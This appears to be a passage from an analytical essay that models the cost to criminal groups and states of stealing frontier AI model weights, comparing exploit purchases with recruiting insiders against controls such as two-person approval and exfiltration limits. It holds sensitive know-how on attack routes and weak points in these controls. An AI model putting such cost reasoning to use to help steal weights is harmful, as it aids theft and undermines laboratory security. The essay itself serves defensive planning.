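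- An employee who already works with the weights, with an 80 percent chance of finishing, costs $5.6 million.
- An employee on the help desk, with a 10 percent chance, costs $45 million.

Recruiting an employee is cheaper per successful theft whenever the employee is more than about 1.3 times as likely as the intruder to get the weights out, so the access each purchase provides can matter more than its price.

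### Controls that remove the cheap options

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls that protect its weights, several of which deal with devices and logins. Employees' computers run only approved software, and staff log in with physical security keys that resist fake login pages. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and privileged users have to log in again every hour. The most sensitive systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the login is valid.

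These controls mainly make cheap hacking harder. In the invented example, the intruder who needed no zero-days paid $1.5 million per success, but that figure assumed the easy ways in that Joyce described on large corporate networks. If the controls work as intended, an attacker is more likely to need an expensive zero-day chain. A login bought from an employee is also worth much less if it works only on approved devices. The employee would then have to take part in person, and would probably want far more than the few thousand dollars criminals offer for a password.

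Anthropic's policy page (2026) also lists October 2024 plans to give researchers tools that don't expose the weights directly and to replace permanent high-level access with temporary access that carries the fewest permissions possible. The company also planned to use fake model weights, which would serve as an alarm because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them.

Cutting the number of people with access makes a random foothold less useful. If 50 of a laboratory's 2,000 computers can reach the weights, an intruder who compromises one at random has a 2.5 percent chance of getting one of those 50. If only ten can, the chance is 0.5 percent.

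The effect on recruitment depends on how many people report an approach. The earlier calculation assumed that one person in ten agrees and that the first report ends the operation. The table shows the recruiter's chance of success for lists of different lengths.

| People with access | A tenth of refusers report it | Half of refusers report it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53% | 18% |
| 10 | 46% | 18% |
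| 5 | 34% | 18% |

When half of those who refuse report the approach, the operation usually ends after the attacker has approached one or two people, so the length of the list hardly matters. On these figures, a laboratory gains more by getting its staff to report approaches than by cutting its list from 50 people to five. A shorter list would still reduce the risk from volunteers, whom nobody has to approach.

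### When two people have to agree

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, so an attacker needs two employees, one employee and one technical compromise, or two technical compromises. The table covers these combinations for the invented example, in which each attempt costs $900,000 with an employee and $1.4 million with a chain, assuming the attacker pays for the second step only if the first works.

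| What the attacker uses | Chance of success | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| One employee, no second approval needed | 20% | $4.5 million |
| One chain, no second approval needed | 40% | $3.5 million |
| Two employees | 4% | $27 million |
| One employee, then one chain | 8% | $14.8 million |
| Two chains with different exploits | 16% | $12.3 million |
| The same chain used twice | Up to 40% | $3.8 million or more |

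For example, with one employee and one chain, the attacker always pays $900,000 and has a 20 percent chance of paying another $1.4 million. The average cost is $1.18 million per attempt, and dividing by 0.08 gives $14.8 million.

Requiring a second approval makes recruitment alone six times as expensive. Its effect on hacking depends on whether the two approvals can fail for the same reason. In the last row, the second compromise costs only $300,000 because the attacker already has the exploits, and it always works when the first one did, so the rule adds less than a tenth to the cost. A laboratory gets the full benefit only if the two approvals don't depend on the same software.

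The table also assumes that the second person checks each request carefully. Anthropic found review weak in a different approval step, where employees check commands before its AI coding agents run them, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop expecting trouble. Staff may take more care over requests to use the weights, which are rarer and more obviously sensitive.

### Getting the file out

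Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems and uses technical controls to keep weights from being written to storage outside its security perimeter. RAND expects frontier models to keep growing, which should make copying them easier to notice.

Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and monitoring has a 5 percent chance each day of detecting and stopping the copy. At 100 megabytes a second, the transfer takes less than six hours. At one megabyte a second, it takes 23 days, and the chance of finishing undetected falls to about 31 percent. The cost per success more than triples on both routes, from $3.5 million to about $11 million for the chain and from $4.5 million to about $15 million for the employee, so the chain is still cheaper. These figures leave out the greater risk of being caught during a slower transfer. Including it would add more to the cost of the employee route,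 because the example assumes a bigger loss there.

Isolated hardware changes the ranking. In the earlier example of a state attacking an isolated network, adding an insider cut the cost per success from $6 million to $2.75 million. Isolation therefore makes an employee more valuable to the attacker, and a laboratory that isolates its weights has more reason to worry about the people who work with them.

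Isolation is difficult for a business whose customers use the model over the internet. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to measure how much those practices would reduce productivity, but it had not concentrated on equally strict physical security. It plans "in the near future" to use isolated environments for some of the systems that answer requests.

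### Which attackers Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The February report describes the standard as protecting weights against most attackers that aren't states, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and companies engaged in espionage. It excludes three groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new attack chains or by compromising an insider;
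- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new chains using zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process the weights. A junior engineer who can request an afternoon's access qualifies. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop these insiders, who are the ones an attacker would most want to recruit, while the insiders it does claim to stop could give an attacker only a foothold.

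This exclusion was narrower until May 2025. Anthropic's policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but an amendment that month excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 that month, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. It applied the standard as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it.

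Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 keeps both exclusions. According to rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day chains. Anthropic's admission about itself is more convincing than its claim about competitors, because it can't inspect their systems and looks better if they have the same weakness. The published version also redacts caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

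Anthropic doesn't promise that its controls would stop an excluded attacker, but the attacker still has to get past them. A state's recruit, for example, needs a second approval like anyone else. Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it more expensive to copy a model's abilities through ordinary use, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

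Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes recommendations for the whole industry that go further than what the company itself covers. According to the summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the industry should ensure that theft of weights would not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access".

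In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. If that doubled the chance of being caught on both routes in the invented example, the cost per success would rise from $4.5 million to $7.5 million for the employee route, but only from $3.5 million to $3.75 million for the chain. The employee would probably also demand more money. But this is a goal, and Anthropic says in the roadmap that it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

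### What a person can carry in their head

Controls on files can't stop an employee from remembering how a model was built. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may exist in code, documents, messages and several people's memories at once. The 20 experts they consulted rated threats from human intelligence as highly feasible for every level of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. Because that rating is for know-how, it is weak evidence of how easily an employee could copy terabytes of weights.

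The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person knows. Much like requiring a second approval, it makes recruitment more expensive. If an attacker needed three employees from three teams, and each had a 20 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of recruiting all three would be 0.8 percent. But some of the most valuable ideas are too simple to divide. Workshop participants said the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

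Unlike the weights, know-how is useful only to an attacker who can train models, but it can improve several generations of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Stealing eight months of progress would therefore cut the cost of a $200 million training run to about $100 million, which the thief would still have to pay.

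A criminal group without that kind of money would want the weights, while a rival developer might prefer the know-how. The documents Linwei Ding took from Google and the meetings allegedly recorded at OpenAI contained know-how rather than weights, so neither case shows what it costs to steal a model.

Each kind of theft can also aid the other. A weight thief needs the model's architecture, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights because it is small and many more people have to know it. Stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

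Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights against OC4 attackers but its insights only against OC2 attackers. A rival that could use either would then find the insights much cheaper to obtain, and would have good reason to seek them from the company's staff.

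## The cheaper route for five levels of attacker

Based on public prices, recruiting an employee looks cheaper for a criminal group, and hacking looks cheaper for a state that uses the same exploits on many targets. Both conclusions are uncertain because they depend on unpublished figures, such as how many laboratory employees would report a recruitment attempt.

### Three exploits or one employee

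Suppose an intrusion needs a full chain for a desktop browser, an exploit for a firewall or VPN appliance, and a Linux privilege escalation. Crowdfense's list prices, as compiled by TrendAI, are $1.5 million for the browser chain and $100,000 for each of the other two, or $1.7 million in total. Three exploits at the average price Peter Williams received would cost about $490,000.

Williams's average may be low. If his contracts had paid the full $4 million they promised for all eight exploits, three would have cost $1.5 million. The list total also depends on which products the laboratory runs, which the attacker can't choose. It falls to $475,000 with Crowdfense's prices for a Firefox chain ($300,000) and a Juniper appliance ($75,000).

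| Purchase | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three exploits, Williams's average | $490,000 | Recorded payments |
| Three exploits, Crowdfense's list | $1.7 million | List price |
| A typical paid American spy since 1990 | $10,000 to $100,000 | Recorded payments |
| The Tesla employee | $1 million | Promised, and refused |
| A contractor | $111,000 to $777,000 | Calculated reservation price |
| A researcher with $6 million of stock | $1,965,000 to $2,955,000 | Calculated reservation price |

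The reservation prices assume a 30 percent chance of being caught and between one and seven years in prison. Most recorded spies were paid far less than three exploits cost, but a careful researcher with stock would cost more than the exploits even at list price. Which route is cheaper on purchase price therefore depends on the employee.

### The inputs

The expected-cost formula divides what an attacker spends and risks on each attempt by the chance of success. For the employee route, counting people is easier. If one person in ten agrees and 80 percent of recruits deliver the weights, the attacker must approach an average of 12.5 people for each stolen copy. About 11 of them refuse, and if half of those report the approach, the attacker faces between five and six reports per copy.

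The table gives a range for each uncertain input, from the value most favorable to the attacker to the least favorable. "Assumed" means that no public source gives the number.

| Input | Best for attacker | Middle | Worst for attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three exploits | $490,000 | $1.1 million | $1.7 million | Recorded price, midpoint, list price |
| Targets sharing the exploits, OC3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
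| Targets sharing the exploits, OC4 | 20 | 10 | 5 | Assumed |
| Operators, per target | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | Assumed |
| Chance that a hack delivers the weights | 40% | 20% | 10% | Assumed |
| Chance that the laboratory discovers the hack | 10% | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| Loss if it does, OC3 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Loss if it does, OC4 | $500,000 | $1 million | $5 million | Assumed |
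| Recruiter's cost per approach | $52,500 | $52,500 | $52,500 | RAND's salary figure for an assumed three months |
| People who agree | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
| Recruits who deliver | 80% | 80% | 80% | Assumed |
| Refusers who report the approach | 10% | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
| Loss per report, OC3 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Assumed |
| Loss per report, OC4 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | Assumed |
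| Payment on delivery | $111,000 | $1 million | $2,955,000 | Contractor's price, Tesla promise, researcher's price |

The middle estimate of the hack's chance of success is 20 percent, down from 40 percent in the earlier invented example, because success here means a complete copy of the weights from a laboratory that protects them seriously. The middle estimate of a state's loss per report is $500,000, down from $2 million, assuming that few reports end with an officer in prison.

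For OC4 in the middle case, each hack costs $110,000 for its share of the exploits, $200,000 for operators and $100,000 for the risk of discovery. Dividing the $410,000 total by 0.2 gives about $2.1 million per stolen copy. The employee route costs $656,000 for the 12.5 approaches, $2.8 million for the reports and $1 million for the payment, for a total of about $4.5 million.

| Expected cost per stolen copy | Best for attacker | Middle | Worst for attacker |
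|---|---|---|---|
| OC3, hack | $1.7 million | $6.5 million | $19.1 million |
| OC3, employee | $0.8 million | $1.9 million | $4.1 million |
| OC4, hack | $0.7 million | $2.1 million | $10.4 million |
| OC4, employee | $0.8 million | $4.5 million | $23.9 million |

The ranges overlap at both levels. The outer columns show the extremes, where either every uncertain input favours the attacker or none does.

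### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* offers an independent check, because it scores how likely an attacker at each level is to carry out each technique. The scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent.

| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
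| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Single zero-days, found by the attacker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale (a ready supply) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

These scores measure useful steps against an average technology company, so they can't replace the chances of success in the calculation. They are still some guide to which routes an attacker would consider.

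### OC1 and OC2: whatever is already open

An OC1 operation has up to $1,000 and an OC2 operation up to $10,000. The cheapest basket of exploits costs $475,000, more than 47 times the OC2 budget, and a single Cisco or Fortinet exploit at list price costs ten times that budget. A recruiter who spent three months on each approach would need more than five times the OC2 budget for one person. RAND's scores of 1 and 2 for bribery, placement and zero-days are consistent with these shortfalls.

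Attackers at these levels are left with known flaws on unpatched machines, exposed passwords and phishing emails. RAND rates all of these at 3 or 4. At the prices BI.ZONE found on criminal forums, either level could also buy basic access to an ordinary company's network, and OC2 could afford administrator access.

Such a foothold is unlikely to lead to the weights. RAND also scored the next step, where an intruder expands illegitimate access, such as by gaining higher permissions. The scores are 2 for OC1 and 3 for OC2, and they already account for the chance of getting in. Controls such as physical security keys and approved devices should lower both scores at a frontier laboratory. AI may have raised them since 2024, because it has made exploits for public flaws very cheap. RAND marked social engineering as a technique that could change very rapidly.

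An OC2 attacker might still be able to bribe a careless insider. A contractor who expected one year in prison if caught would have $370,000 at stake, and if they put the risk of being caught at 2 percent, they would need a bribe of only $7,400. The attacker could pay that but would have to find such a person within a few weeks. A score of 1 for bribery allows for this possibility, since it covers any chance of success up to 20 percent.

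### OC3: a willing insider, or homemade exploits

OC3's budget of up to $1 million is less than Crowdfense's list price for the browser chain alone. At the Williams average, the three exploits and their operators would cost $690,000, so the budget would allow one attempt, with a 20 percent chance of success. If the budget also has to cover wages, ten people at RAND's salary figure would cost $700,000 over four months, and the remaining $300,000 wouldn't buy the exploits.

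The attacker can afford to recruit a contractor, but not a researcher with valuable stock. In the middle case, a recruiter makes just under two approaches on average, at a cost of about $95,000, before someone agrees or reports the recruiter. Adding $777,000 for the contractor keeps the total below $1 million, with about a 15 percent chance of getting the weights.

If someone who already works with the weights volunteered to sell them for $100,000, an OC3 group would spend a tenth of its budget for an assumed 80 percent chance of getting them. Nothing else the group could buy comes close to that, but it can't arrange for a volunteer to appear. More than half of the American spies in Herbig's data whose route is known volunteered, so a laboratory shouldn't dismiss the possibility.

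RAND gives OC3 a 4 for both bribery and single zero-days, but in the calculation the employee costs less than a third as much as the hack. The results differ partly because RAND scored attackers who find their own zero-days. If the group's researchers wrote exploits at $52,500 each, the figure derived earlier from RAND's 2017 study, the hack would cost $1.8 million per copy, slightly less than the employee.

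A browser chain is much harder to build than an average exploit, but XBOW built one for about $43,500 in AI charges and labour, after months of preparation. A skilled group that uses AI well may therefore find hacking as cheap as recruiting. A group that has to buy its exploits is worse off, and RAND's score of 2 for zero-days at scale suggests that few OC3 attackers could keep spares.

OC3 also covers companies engaged in industrial espionage, which have more to lose than a gang. Being caught cost Sinovel $59 million. If only one report in 50 led to a loss that large, the loss would average $1.2 million per report, and hacking would become the cheaper route for such a company.

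### OC4: either route fits the budget

An OC4 operation could buy all three exploits at list price with 17 percent of its $10 million budget. It seldom has to spend the full price on one target, because it can reuse the exploits on others.

In the middle case, the hack costs less than half as much as recruiting an employee. The payment doesn't explain the difference, because an employee who asked for nothing would still cost $3.5 million per copy, mostly because some employees would report being approached. If employees' convictions led more than about 28 percent of those approached to agree, instead of 10 percent, recruiting an employee would be cheaper than the hack even with the $1 million payment.

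RAND's scores support the same conclusion, with a 5 for single zero-days, a 4 for bribery and a 3 for candidate placement. The support is modest because a one-point gap could be as small as the difference between 79 and 81 percent. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, and RAND specifically notes many differing opinions about zero-days at scale.

### OC5: exposure, time and certainty

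Even the highest figure in the results, $23.9 million, is 2.4 percent of an OC5 budget. RAND gives all four bribery, placement and zero-day techniques a 5 at this level, so the two routes score the same. An attacker with this much money will care less about cost than about how visible each route is, how long it takes and how likely it is to work.

Recruiting an employee is more visible than hacking if the attacker has no source inside the laboratory to begin with. In the middle case, recruitment leads to between five and six reported approaches per stolen copy. Hacking takes five attempts per copy, and the laboratory would discover one of them only about half the time. A state that already has a source inside avoids the reports.

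Recruitment is also slower. A single recruiter who made 12.5 approaches of three months each would need about three years. Several recruiters could work at once, but their approaches might alert the laboratory sooner. Candidate placement also takes patience, and it gains more between OC4 and OC5 than any other technique in the table, rising from 3 to 5. Rapid hiring makes placement easier, and Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that the leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees.

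Paying for more attempts can make success nearly certain only if the laboratory learns nothing from failed attacks. If each hack had an independent 20 percent chance of success, 14 attempts would give the state a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once and would cost about $5.7 million. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, the state's overall chance would never exceed about 35 percent, however many attempts it paid for.

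The state would then do better to prepare one attempt thoroughly, which may mean combining exploits with an insider. The combination matters most for isolated networks. RAND scores digital access to them at 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, so an OC4 attacker needs an insider more to cross the gap.

### What would reverse the result

In the middle case, recruiting an employee is cheaper at OC3 and hacking is cheaper at OC4. The table changes one input at a time and shows the point where the other route becomes cheaper.

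| Input | OC3: the hack becomes cheaper if | OC4: the employee becomes cheaper if |
|---|---|---|
| Targets sharing the exploits | More than six share them | One target bears the full cost |
| Refusers who report | No value is enough | Fewer than 7 percent report |
| Loss per reported approach | It exceeds $866,000 | It is below $70,000 |
| Loss if the laboratory discovers the hack | No value is enough | It exceeds $5.8 million |
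| Employees needed | The attacker needs two | No number is enough |
| People who agree | Fewer than 2 percent agree | More than 28 percent agree |
| Payment on delivery | It exceeds $5.6 million | No value is enough |

The number of targets matters more to the criminal group than to the state. A criminal group that used the same exploits on seven companies would find hacking cheaper than recruiting. The result for OC4 changes only if the state uses its exploits on a single target, as it might if it built them specially for the laboratory.

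No laboratory has published how many employees report approaches. According to Mint, OpenAI warns its staff about outsiders who offer money, listen in cafes or try to seduce them, and one training scenario features a spy who befriends an employee at a playground. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. These warnings should make employees more likely to report approaches, and the 7 percent threshold is low enough that even a modest effect would keep the hack cheaper for a state.

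The assumed loss per report is a weaker point in the OC4 result. A service that recruits only online might lose $50,000 per report instead of $500,000, which would cut the cost of the employee route to $1.9 million, slightly less than the hack. But if half as many people agreed to help a recruiter they had never met, that cost would rise to $2.9 million, and the hack would be cheaper again.

Having to recruit two employees instead of one raises an OC3 group's cost from $1.9 million to $8.1 million. If the same exploits could defeat both approvals, the hack would cost little more than its usual $6.5 million. If the second approval runs on different software, the group would need another set of exploits, and recruiting two employees would be much cheaper than the hack.

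### Raising an attacker's costs

A sensible attacker takes the cheaper route, so a defence that affects only the more expensive route achieves little. The table shows how several changes would affect the middle case.

| Expected cost per stolen copy | OC3, employee | OC3, hack | OC4, employee | OC4, hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | $1.9 million | $6.5 million | $4.5 million | $2.1 million |
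| 90 percent of refusers report | $2.2 million | $6.5 million | $6.7 million | $2.1 million |
| Exploits cost twice as much | $1.9 million | $12.0 million | $4.5 million | $2.6 million |
| Both routes half as likely to deliver the weights | $2.9 million | $13.1 million | $7.9 million | $4.1 million |
| Second approval, on different software | $8.1 million | $39.2 million | $24.5 million | $12.3 million |

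More reporting barely changes the cheaper route at either level, although a report may still save a particular laboratory by ending an operation. Doubling the price of exploits would add about half a million dollars to the state's cost per copy and wouldn't affect the criminal group's cheaper route. Sanctions on brokers might help to raise prices that much. Higher prices would do more against groups that have no prospect of recruiting anyone.

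Limits on copying the weights raise the cost of both routes. RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it, and for defence against OC4 attackers it adds hardware-enforced limits on output. A second approval that runs on different software raises costs the most, by four to six times. RAND's benchmark for stopping OC3 attackers includes two independent layers of security.

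The same benchmark is the first to include a programme against insider threats. The level below, meant to stop OC2, excludes insiders from its threat model, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A laboratory that stopped at that lower level would leave open the cheapest route for a criminal group, by this calculation. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) similarly concluded from the recording device that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

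Catching insiders more often also raises the price they would ask. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out where the device came from and which employee planted it, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", Mint reported. If such tools raised the chance of being caught from 30 to 60 percent, the researcher with $6 million of stock would want $5.9 million, enough to make hacking cheaper for an OC3 group. Someone who underestimates the risk would raise their price much less, so a laboratory has reason to tell its staff how it catches people.
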